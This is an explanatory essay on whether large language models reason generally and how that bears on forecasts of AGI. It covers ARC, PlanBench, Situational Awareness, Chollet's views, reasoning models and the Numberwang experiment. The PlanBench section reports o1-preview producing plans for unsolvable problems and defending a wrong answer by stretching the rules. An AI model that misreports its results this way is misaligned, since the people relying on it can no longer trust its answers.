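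In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported about 50% on a sample of the public puzzles using GPT-4o, which had scored 9% by itself. He showed the model the grids and asked it to reason about the rule and write a short Python program to apply it. He repeated this thousands of times for every puzzle. He ran each program on the demonstrations and kept those that turned every first grid into the correct second grid. GPT-4o also revised some of the failed programs after seeing their output. He then ran the programs that passed on the test grid and used the most common result as the answer.

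If a single program has a one in a thousand chance of being right, 5,000 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance, or more than 99%, of producing at least one right program, and checking the programs against the demonstrations will usually identify it. A sceptic could therefore say that the search solved the puzzle and the LLM supplied guesses. Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency, and people solve ARC puzzles after considering a handful of ideas. He had also argued for years that progress would come from combining deep learning with a search over programs, so a result from that combination hardly refuted him.

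But this only works if the guesses are good. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, point out that a generator of random strings might also produce the right answer eventually, but too rarely to be useful. There are far more possible programs of even a hundred characters than any computer could try, so an LLM that finds the right one within a few thousand attempts must have inferred a good deal from the three demonstrations. Greenblatt thought that GPT-4o's trouble reading grids caused many of the remaining failures, which would make the result an underestimate of its reasoning. The score itself was also in some doubt, because the public puzzles had been on the internet for years and may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

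Much of the disagreement was about whether to judge the LLM alone or a system built around it. One success in a thousand tries is a poor record for an LLM that is supposed to reason reliably, but a system built around that LLM can still solve new problems this way if it uses enough compute. Making so many tries is practical only when each one is easy to check, as it is with ARC's demonstrations but often isn't in AI research.

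### Longer calculations and crowded calendars

ARC puzzles are short, and they test novelty much more than accuracy over many steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues studied that accuracy using tasks that break down into many small steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. They represented each task as a graph in which every step feeds into later ones, which allowed them to make a task longer without changing its rules. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when it multiplied two three-digit numbers, and 4% when the numbers had four digits.

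Long multiplication of three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and four-digit numbers take 16. If GPT-4 had made errors at a constant rate per product, its 59% accuracy on the shorter problems would imply about 39% on the longer ones. It actually scored 4%, so the compounding of small errors, which Douglas and Bricken favour as the explanation for failures on long tasks, accounts for only part of the decline. Dziri and colleagues thought that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training, and that the matches ran out as the problems grew. In support of this, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on multiplication was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even though the method for long multiplication is the same at any size.

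The evidence from everyday scheduling was weaker. *Natural Plan* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) asked LLMs to plan trips across Europe, arrange to see friends around San Francisco, and find meeting times in busy calendars. The prompts contained all the necessary flights, travel times and appointments. No model reached 50% on any of the three tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on trip planning, at 34.8%, and every model scored below 5% on trips to ten cities. Asking the models to check and correct their own trip plans made the results worse.

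The June post cited these results, then warned readers about them after a commenter found a number of errors in the paper. The commenter said that the official answer to one meeting problem relied on a journey whose length wasn't given and left out a friend the traveller was supposed to meet. Another problem involves a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. These add up to 16 days, so the trip is possible only if a day of travel counts in both cities. The prompts didn't state this convention, although the five solved examples in each prompt would have illustrated it.

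The marking was a more general problem, because Zheng and colleagues gave credit only for plans identical to the official one, assuming that each problem had a single solution. Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025), in *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, found that some problems had several, so a model could lose marks for a valid plan. They gave newer models 100 problems from each task and accepted any plan that met all the stated requirements. Even then, the large reasoning models of 2025 had difficulty with trips and meetings, although they solved every calendar problem. This suggests that the marking was not the only reason for the low scores of 2024. But the exact percentages from 2024 are not very reliable, and they add little to the evidence from Blocksworld, where a program can check whether any plan is valid.

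### What a transformer could compute in principle

Some people doubted that more training would ever fix these failures, because of how LLMs work. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new word. This limits how many operations they can perform in sequence for each word, however hard the question. An LLM that has to answer immediately cannot carry out a procedure that needs more consecutive steps than its layers allow.

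Writing the steps out removes this limit, because the model can read what it has written and continue from there. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem (its square or cube, for instance), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers can compute anything a computer can, given unlimited steps and perfectly precise arithmetic.

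The theorem proves that suitable values exist for the network's adjustable numbers, but not that training will find them. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time to predict the training text better, and a collection of shortcuts that works on most of the text may be much easier to reach than a general procedure. For example, deciding whether a plan exists in Blocksworld takes only polynomial time, as Valmeekam and colleagues note, so some transformer can do it without error if it writes out its working. Yet when they trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with correct plans, it solved only 122 of the 600 test problems. The training examples contained plans but no working, so the experiment doesn't show what training on written-out reasoning would have achieved.

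## June 2024: why forecasts were said to turn on generality

Within days of each other in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and François Chollet made opposing forecasts based on the same LLMs. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought LLMs could be doing an AI researcher's job by 2027. Chollet thought no amount of scaling would make an LLM generally intelligent. Later that month, a LessWrong user called eggsyntax identified whether LLMs can reason generally as a crux for forecasts of AI progress.

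### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. He adds growth in physical compute, the calculations used to train a model, to growth in algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as one OOM, because it has the same effect as ten times the chips. He calls the total "effective compute".

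| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The figures in the second column are extrapolations. Two more OOMs of compute would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, which Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027. Three would take a cluster costing over $100 billion, which he thought plausible. For algorithms, he extended a trend of about half an OOM a year. His best guess of 5 OOMs in total is somewhat generous, since the 2 OOMs of compute he thought very likely and his best guess for algorithms add up to only 4.

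Aschenbrenner then converts OOMs into abilities by analogy. He compares GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another jump of that size should produce something like an expert with a PhD. This is the least rigorous part of the argument, because nobody knows what benchmark score would show that a model can do a researcher's work. His best support is the record of failed predictions that the trend would stop. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions released in 2021, and MATH's creators thought that making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve the rest. The best models reached 50% within about a year and over 90% by 2024.

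In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts "unhobbling" as well as scale. This is his word for removing obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability. Better training after the first stage, tools and scaffolds raised the same GPT-4 base model's score from 5% to nearly 40% on a set of METR's tasks. He thought the largest remaining handicap was that models could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). He guessed that humans think at 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens would be a few minutes' work and millions would be months of work. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute for thinking had helped as much as one more OOM of training compute. If the same ratio held for LLMs, four more OOMs of thinking would help as much as about three more of training.

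To use that much thinking, a model would have to plan, search for solutions and notice its own mistakes. Aschenbrenner called this a "System II outer loop", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought, and guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it. His forecast therefore depended on general reasoning, but he treated it as a modest addition to what GPT-4 could already do.

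He admitted that the error bars were large. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out" if they found no way around this. He also expected growth in spending and chips to slow sharply after the early 2030s. He therefore thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive this decade, but might be a long way off if it didn't.

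### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that this is the only job AI has to automate to start a feedback loop. Robotics and laboratory biology can be automated later, because AI researchers work on computers.

1. By 2027, the chips available for running models could support the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. Allowing for their higher speed, he puts the increase in research effort at about a millionfold.
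2. The new researchers bring no extra compute for experiments, so progress speeds up by far less than a million times. He assumes ten.
3. Ten times the trend of half an OOM a year is five OOMs in a year. Human researchers would need a decade for that.

The second step matters most, and the factor of ten is a judgement. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would waste less compute because they could check their code endlessly and predict many results without running the experiment. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. His friend James Bradbury objected that universities have at least tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress, which suggests that compute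 is the limit. Aschenbrenner answered that most academics had been working on other things and didn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. This may explain why academics contributed less, but it doesn't show that a million times the effort would multiply the output of a fixed stock of chips by ten.

He accepts that ideas get harder to find. By his rough estimate, algorithmic efficiency had grown a hundredfold in four years while a leading laboratory's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold. If staff growth approximates growth in cumulative effort, efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of effort, so r is about 2, well above 1. But the staff's growing supply of chips helped to produce those gains, so r would probably be lower if the supply were held fixed.

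### Chollet's reply to the optimists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, put the optimists' case to Chollet. Chollet answered that people use the word "reasoning" for two different abilities. One is recognising a type of problem, fetching a stored method and putting in the new values. The other is building a new method on the spot from pieces of others when no stored one fits. He thought LLMs did the first very well and the second hardly at all. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, although the method is identical. On this view, a bigger model has more stored methods, and so more skill, but is no more intelligent.

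Patel's best counterexample was that Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet supposed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. He said that if LLMs could learn new things so efficiently, they would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are much simpler than a language. The low ARC scores were a problem for the optimists, as Patel agreed. But Chollet's explanation of the translation is too easy, because an unidentified template could account for almost any success. He did say that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were truly new to it, or a score of 80% on ARC without training aimed at the test.

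*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* sums up Chollet's position as the claim that LLMs will never do the work of AI researchers, even if developers scale them much further. Chollet didn't put it that way in the interview. He said that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing gains but would not lead to AGI. He also said that an employer would probably notice on the first day that a new programmer was an LLM, and that there would be more software engineers in five years. He accepted that memorised methods could automate many jobs, as long as the work didn't change. The claim about researchers follows if their work keeps changing.

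Chollet also used the interview to launch the ARC Prize, which he set up with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The prize fund was a little over $1 million, with $500,000 for the first team to score 85% on the hidden puzzles. Entrants had to publish their methods, and their programs had to run without internet access on one modest chip, with about seven minutes for each puzzle. These rules excluded the largest commercial models, so an unclaimed prize would not have shown that those models couldn't score 85%. Knoop and Chollet therefore planned a separate test for bigger systems.

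Patel reported that his most optimistic friends agreed with Chollet that LLMs lacked deliberate reasoning. Much like Aschenbrenner, they expected developers to add it within a couple of years by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet thought that adding it would be hard, unlike storing knowledge.

### Three questions and five probabilities

In the June post, eggsyntax turned this disagreement into a sequence of questions.

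1. Is the limit real? If LLMs failed at stacking blocks and at ARC because of poor tests or ordinary unreliability, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more plausible.
2. If the limit is real, will scale remove it? If so, timelines stay short, since bigger models were already on the way. The evidence was mixed: bigger models did better on ordinary block problems but still failed almost completely on disguised ones.
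3. If scale won't remove it, will scaffolds and tools work around it? If they do, short timelines survive, though a model that needs an outside tool for every piece of careful thought may be too slow for many uses. Research is one area where slow thinking would still be worth paying for.

The forecast gets longer only if LLMs really are limited in general reasoning, scaling doesn't remove the limit, and scaffolding doesn't get around it. In that case, eggsyntax argued, dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. If, for example, these conditions have chances of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the previous ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 25%. So someone can find the evidence against LLMs' general reasoning convincing and still expect AGI soon.

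The post gave these estimates, which eggsyntax revised in November after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

| Outcome | Probability, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving at block problems and ARC as they scale | 75% |
| LLMs alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), running Python in a loop, reaches 85% | 60% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% |
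| The current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, improves enough to do original AI research | 65% |

The 65% estimate is the one that matters for timelines, and it is also the vaguest. It has no date and no test for what counts as original research, and eggsyntax would not have bet on either side at those odds. It covers LLMs with scaffolds and tools, not LLMs reasoning generally by themselves. The estimate for ARC two generations on is higher, at 75%, which implies at least a 10% chance that systems pass ARC but the architecture never becomes capable of original research.

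### When a question is a crux

Whether generality is a crux for someone depends on two further forecasts: the chance of AGI by some date if LLMs are general, and the chance if they aren't. Call these *a* and *b*, and let *g* be the person's credence that LLMs are general. The overall forecast is

*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 60% and *b* is 15%. At a credence of 65%, the forecast is 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 15%, or about 44%. If new evidence raises the credence to 85%, the forecast rises to about 53%. Now suppose that *b* is 50%, perhaps because the person expects some other kind of AI to arrive soon. The same evidence then raises the forecast only from 56.5% to 58.5%. The forecast changes by the change in credence multiplied by the gap between *a* and *b*, so generality is a crux only if that gap is wide.

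By the same arithmetic, disagreement about whether LLMs are general can explain a large gap between forecasts only if *a* and *b* are far apart. With *a* at 60% and *b* at 15%, someone who is 95% sure that LLMs are general gives AGI a 58% chance, and someone who is 5% sure gives it 17%. If *b* is 50% instead, their forecasts are less than ten points apart. Even someone certain that LLMs are general would give AGI only a 60% chance in the first case, because money, data or chips might still run out.

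Some sceptics at the time did think generality was this important. A commenter on *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the interview, wrote that much of the case for working on AI safety assumes that the current approach and more scale are enough. The commenter found this implausible and stopped following the argument there. Eighteen months after the June post, eggsyntax still thought generality had strong implications for timelines. However, there are three good reasons to think *b* is higher than sceptics suppose.

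### Is partial generality enough?

AI research may not require much generality. Aschenbrenner points out that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple. One was adding a layer's input back to its output, and another was correcting a mistake in earlier work on how large to make a model for a given amount of training. An LLM that recombines known methods might find more advances like these. Chollet's concession that memorised methods can automate a great deal of work also supports this view.

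But a simple idea may still be hard to find, and people looking back don't see all the simple ideas that failed. Each discovery also changes the research that follows by making some old methods obsolete, so research fits poorly under Chollet's exception, which covers only work that stays the same.

*Situational Awareness* acknowledges that partial automation can also speed up research only so much. If AI does 70% of the work, research goes at most 3.3 times as fast. In Aschenbrenner's slower scenario, systems with blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, and more than 3 times as fast a year later, when they can do over 90% of the work. Research becomes ten times as fast only when the last blind spots are gone, in 2028 or 2029. He expects removing them to take a few years at most because he thinks they are minor. If Chollet is right about what is missing, it could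 take much longer.

A factor of two still matters for a timeline. If people working at the old pace were 12 years from AGI (an invented figure), doubling the pace would cut that to 6. So partial generality raises *b*, which makes generality less of a crux, though it is still one. The objection also shows that a yes-or-no question about generality is too crude. Chollet agreed with Patel that LLMs cover the earliest part of a spectrum of generalisation, so it would be more useful to ask how much of the research job a system with a given degree of generality could do.

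### Could a clumsy researcher find its own replacement?

An LLM that reasons badly might still discover an architecture that reasons well, because it could make many attempts and would need only one to succeed. The obvious objection is that inventing a new kind of AI is about as unfamiliar as research problems get, so a system that recombines old methods should be weakest at it.

Making many attempts can compensate for a low success rate if each attempt takes little enough time and computing power to test. Ryan Greenblatt's ARC system could run thousands of bad programs because checking one took almost no time. Testing an architecture requires a training run, though not always a large one. Aschenbrenner notes that the original transformer was trained on eight chips in a few days. Suppose that each test takes eight chips for three days and a company sets aside 10,000 chips for testing. If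 one proposal in a thousand is good, the company can run a thousand tests at once and finish in three days. If only one in a million is good, a million tests take more than six years. These estimates also depend on a small test reliably identifying the good proposal, and some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

This objection is therefore strong only if LLMs are mediocre, rather than hopeless, at proposing new architectures. The tests of early 2024 couldn't show which they were, because none of them required a model to propose research.

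### How long would a missing breakthrough take?

If LLMs do need a breakthrough, people might make it soon without AI's help, so one can't infer how many years away AGI is from the claim that it is "at least one significant breakthrough away". Later arguments about whether AI needs a new paradigm often had the same problem.

In a rough model where the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, a 3% yearly chance adds up to about 14% over five years, and a 13% yearly chance adds up to about 50%. These totals are close to the two values of *b* used above, if we generously assume that AGI follows the breakthrough immediately. So someone who regards generality as a crux for a five-year forecast probably thinks the missing idea has only a few percent chance of being found in any given year.

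*Situational Awareness* gives reason to expect more than that, since laboratories were about to spend billions of dollars on new training methods and many promising ones remained untried. Chollet, by contrast, told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it led other companies to stop publishing their research and drew nearly everyone into working on LLMs. But he was describing a period when LLMs were still improving quickly. If they stalled, investors and researchers would have good reason to try something else, and the yearly chance of a breakthrough would rise just when the sceptics' forecast depends on its staying low.

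## September 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and the revised estimates

In September 2024, three months after Dwarkesh Patel quoted optimists who were waiting for developers to try adding deliberate reasoning to LLMs, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Researchers could now give these models the tests that earlier LLMs had failed.

### Rewarding correct answers

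Training an LLM to predict text makes the word the author wrote more probable, whether or not the author was right. Authors also leave out much of their thinking. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* pointed out that even textbooks skip steps that readers can fill in, so a model sees few complete examples of someone working through a problem.

Training on checkable answers follows a different procedure.

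1. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each with its own working and final answer.
3. The computer marks the answers.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones.
5. The adjusted model attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats.

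OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), automatic checks probably supplied the rewards in mathematics and programming, while people graded less formal skills, such as breaking a task into parts.

This could plausibly produce general reasoning. Suppose a model solving equations sometimes substitutes its answer back in and finds a mistake. Those attempts more often end in a correct answer, so training reinforces the habit of checking, even though nobody told the model to check. Checking would also help with stacking blocks or debugging an experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved that a transformer can carry out general procedures if it writes down enough steps, and training might find such procedures in this way.

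But the same rewards also encourage models to learn a stock method for each common type of problem. ARC Prize took this view of o1 and described the change as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". It expected such models to do well where familiar patterns of reasoning applied and to keep struggling with problems that needed a new one. If that is right, practice on checkable problems may do little for the parts of research where there is no known answer to check against.

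### Stacking blocks with o1

Within a week of the release, Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview on PlanBench, their collection of planning problems.

| Test | Best earlier LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain problems, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings instead of words | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain problems, 6 to 20 blocks | Not given | 23.6% |
| Recognising that a problem has no solution | Generally 0% | 27% |

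The rise on disguised problems is the most important result, because the group designed the disguise to separate reasoning from recall. o1-mini also solved far more of the disguised problems than LLaMA 3.1 405B (19.1% against 0.8%), even though it did slightly worse on the plain ones (56.6% against 62.6%). So the new training did more than make the models familiar with blocks problems.

PlanBench had been public since 2022, so o1-preview's training data might have included the disguised problems. The group tested this by generating new random strings, which no training data could have contained, and the model still solved 37.3% of the problems. The drop from 52.8% may reflect some memorisation, but random strings are also harder to keep track of. OpenAI may still have trained o1 on other planning problems, since a program can check a plan as easily as it can check arithmetic.

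The longer problems needed plans of at least 20 steps, and o1-preview solved only 26 of 110. Each step was harder in longer problems, perhaps because there were more blocks to keep track of. Every short problem needed at least two steps, so the model's 97.8% success rate on them implies an error rate of at most about 1.1% per step. If errors had continued at that rate, it would have solved at least 64% of problems with 40 steps. OpenAI also seems to have limited how much this early version could write before answering, which may have lowered the score.

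The researchers made problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, such as requiring block c to be on d while d is on c. In 54% of these cases o1-preview produced a full plan anyway, and in another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation. It sometimes defended a wrong answer by stretching the rules, once claiming that a was "on" c because a was on b and b was on c. With random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models hardly ever made this mistake because they hardly ever declared any problem impossible.

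These results cost $42.12 per 100 problems, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o, and the researchers spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in less than a week. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem at almost no cost.

In response, Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an approximate reasoner, a considerable concession because they had described earlier LLMs as approximate retrievers. But they concluded that the gains were not "general or robust", and argued that evaluations should also consider cost and whether a system can guarantee correct answers. eggsyntax thought the same results should make people significantly more confident that LLMs can reason generally.

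A smaller study supports parts of both readings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, tested GPT-4 and the o1 models on about ten problems from each of six domains. o1-preview solved every problem in two domains where GPT-4 had solved 40% and 10%, but none in three others, including one about a robot barman that must keep a hand free to fill a glass. When the researchers replaced the names of actions with arbitrary symbols in two domains, GPT-4 solved no problems and o1-preview still solved some, though fewer than before.

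### o3 and the ARC puzzles

The first ARC results for reasoning models were unimpressive. o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public evaluation puzzles, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. o1-preview took 70 hours to work through the 400 puzzles, while Claude took 30 minutes. On unpublished puzzles, o1-preview was slightly ahead, with 18% against 14%. eggsyntax counted o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4o's 9% as evidence for general reasoning, but Claude's similar score makes that evidence weak.

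In December 2024, OpenAI showed an early version of its next model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the model's results on 100 unpublished puzzles.

| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

A person charged about $5 per puzzle. The dollar figures for o3 are estimates, and ARC Prize has changed them more than once. Willison (2024) recorded an original figure of $6,677 for running the 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting (*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*), and ARC Prize's page now gives ten times that. Based on the token counts, which are more reliable, about 170 times the computation roughly halved the number of failures.

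François Chollet, who wrote the analysis, called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that people would need to update their intuitions about AI. In his view, o3 could combine stored methods into a new one for each puzzle, which earlier LLMs could hardly do. He thought it did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, using another model to rate them, but he admitted that this was speculation. The explanation was also convenient for him, because it matched the approach he had long favoured. He didn't think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people find easy, and he expected it to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2.

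o3 came close to meeting the condition that Chollet had set in June for changing his mind, a score of 80% without training aimed at the test, but OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. This broke no rule, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) makes clear: those puzzles exist to teach the basic concepts that the test assumes. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it contributed.

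OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% in its low setting and 53% in its medium setting. In the high setting it left many puzzles unfinished, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and ARC Prize kept those partial results off its leaderboard. For some months, the most famous evidence of general reasoning therefore came from a model that the public couldn't use. The doubt this raised lasted until late 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5%. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 Pro cost roughly 390 times less than the o3 preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That would be about $12 per puzzle.

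### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

eggsyntax accused Kambhampati's group of moving the goalposts, and wrote in a footnote of having to hold back from yelling about it. The group had used disguised problems to argue that LLMs don't reason. When a model solved half of them, the group asked about cost and guarantees, which PlanBench had not measured before. Neither has much to do with whether a system can reason. People can't guarantee correct plans either, as the group's own study of human planners had found. Fast Downward's perfect score is also beside the point, because it can do nothing except plan.

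The group's wording also deserves some of the criticism. Classing o1 as a "large reasoning model" rather than an LLM let the group keep its claim that LLMs still can't plan. The distinction matters to the history of the debate because Chollet had said that scaling alone would not be enough, and o1 needed a new kind of training. But forecasters want to know what developers can build next, whatever it is called. Chollet had also expected deliberate reasoning to be hard to add, and Patel's friends were closer to the truth on that point.

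The longer problems and the unsolvable ones are fairer tests. Researchers were already asking in 2023 whether LLMs could follow a known procedure on longer problems, and someone who understands the rules of stacking blocks should notice that a problem is unsolvable when two of its goals contradict each other.

Sceptics can also reply that a system may pass a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was meant to test. ARC Prize estimated that brute-force search with no AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1, and by December 2024 a large combination of low-compute competition entries had scored 81% on its hidden puzzles. Hardly anyone thinks those entries could do research. The same doubt arose about ARC-AGI-2 after a system built by the company Poetiq exceeded the average human score. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*,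 an observer objects that Poetiq's method is specific to the puzzles.

This reply is sound, but it only makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with general reasoning would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a system without it would pass 30% of the time. Someone who starts 65% confident that a system reasons generally should be about 85% confident after it passes. If systems without general reasoning would instead pass 70% of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to about 70%, whereas a failure lowers it to about 38%. So a sceptic can reasonably learn more from failures than from passes, but can't reasonably count failures as evidence while ignoring passes.

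By this standard, the random strings are better evidence than ARC. A system that only recalled old problems would have almost no chance of producing a valid plan in a vocabulary invented that week, and o1-preview did so 224 times out of 600. The result supports eggsyntax's modest claim in the comments that o1-preview undermined the best evidence that LLMs can't reason at all about novel problems, but it doesn't support the view that LLMs reason about them reliably.

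### Numberwang

eggsyntax wanted a test that resembled research more closely, and wanted people to say in advance what its results would mean to them. In January 2025, eggsyntax and ncase (2025), in *Numberwang*, reported a pilot experiment based on a task by the psychologist Peter Wason. A model saw three lists of whole numbers that obeyed a hidden rule and had to work out the rule by proposing more lists. It could test five lists in each round, for up to 19 rounds, and learned after each round which lists obeyed the rule.

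The experiment used 10 rules of varying difficulty, chosen from 60 written for the study. The easiest required the numbers to increase. Others required an odd count of odd numbers, or allowed only multiples of 3 or 5 that weren't multiples of 15. Eleven models tried each rule once. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the test lists and judged the final answers, with instructions to be lenient.

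Most of the models did very badly, and the average score was 11%. Four found no rules, five found one each, o1-preview found three, and the Claude model that also acted as judge found four. Claude's lead over o1-preview probably means little, because Claude found only three rules in each of two reruns, and the authors had refined the prompt mostly by testing it on that model.

Apart from answers in an unreadable format, the main failure was confirmation bias. The prompt instructed the models to generate six different hypotheses in every round and look for tests that could disprove them, but they mostly tested lists that fitted their existing hypotheses. When evidence contradicted a hypothesis, some models added exceptions to it instead of dropping it. Smaller models also made arithmetic mistakes.

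o1-preview's attempt at one rule shows how this happened. The rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime, and the three examples had five, three and seven items. In its first round, o1-preview tested five lists of three numbers to see whether common factors mattered. It then tried negative numbers, repeats, an empty list, single numbers and pairs. It correctly noticed that lists with one item failed, and concluded that any list of two or more whole numbers was acceptable. It had used only 4 of its 19 rounds and had never tried a list of four, which would have refuted the answer at once.

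It is hard to tell how people would have done. Only about 20% of Wason's subjects found his rule, the easiest of the ten, but he had deliberately given them a misleading example. The authors won all four informal games they played against each other, in 2 to 11 turns, but they were hardly typical players. The models had no software to help them track their hypotheses, and about two rules per model ended in errors that may have lowered the scores.

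Not every rule was new to the models. One was a variant of the hailstone sequence, a well-known mathematical curiosity, and it proved easier for them than the authors had expected. A model could therefore score low in Numberwang because of poor tooling or succeed from memory.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, later ran a similar experiment with newer models, using rules about which playing cards may follow one another. A correct guess earned up to 30 points, with deductions for each extra turn and each wrong guess. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 17.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.0, so they found well over half of the rules. Nearly all the models were overconfident. When they claimed to be 80% sure, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was too cautious and waited more than four turns on average to guess after finding the right rule. The results suggest that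 finding a rule had become easier for models than judging when they had found it, although the card rules are not directly comparable with Numberwang's.

### Zorples

To rule out recall, eggsyntax planned a larger experiment in which a computer would generate small imaginary worlds at random. In the example from *Numberwang*, a world contains objects called zorples. Each zorple has a numerical "zibblosity" and may or may not be "quizzleplistic". The model can "splorficate" or "wuzzle" a zorple, but isn't told that splorficating doubles its zibblosity. The model chooses experiments, an automatic laboratory assistant reports the results, and the model then has to predict new results or write down the laws.

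This design improves on the pilot because each world is invented for the test, so no training text describes its laws. The experimenters can also include several interacting laws and make a world as simple or complicated as they like. The post asked readers what result they expected and whether a different one would change their minds, which makes it harder for them to change their standards after seeing the results.

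The design and the pilot are public, including the pilot's rules, prompts and transcripts. The results of the larger experiment are known only from eggsyntax's brief summary in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, which still marks the full account as forthcoming. According to the summary, LLMs can do scientific research in new toy worlds, but unreliably. It omits the success rates, the names of the models and the complexity of the worlds, so nobody else can check how broadly the result applies. eggsyntax expects the unreliability to fade, because METR has found that models become more reliable over time at a fairly predictable rate.

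Even a complete success would cover only a small part of research, since these worlds supply the question and their experiments cost nothing. eggsyntax and ncase warned in the pilot that LLMs might need to be several orders of magnitude larger to handle important real problems alone. They also thought that even if LLMs failed, a scientist directing a handful of them could still work a few times faster.

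### The revised estimates

eggsyntax's revised probabilities of November 2024 came before o3. The estimate that the current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, would become able to do original AI research rose from 65% to 80%. The chance that the next generation of models would reach 85% on ARC with the help of a Python loop rose from 60% to 75%, and the chance for the generation after that rose from 75% to 90%.

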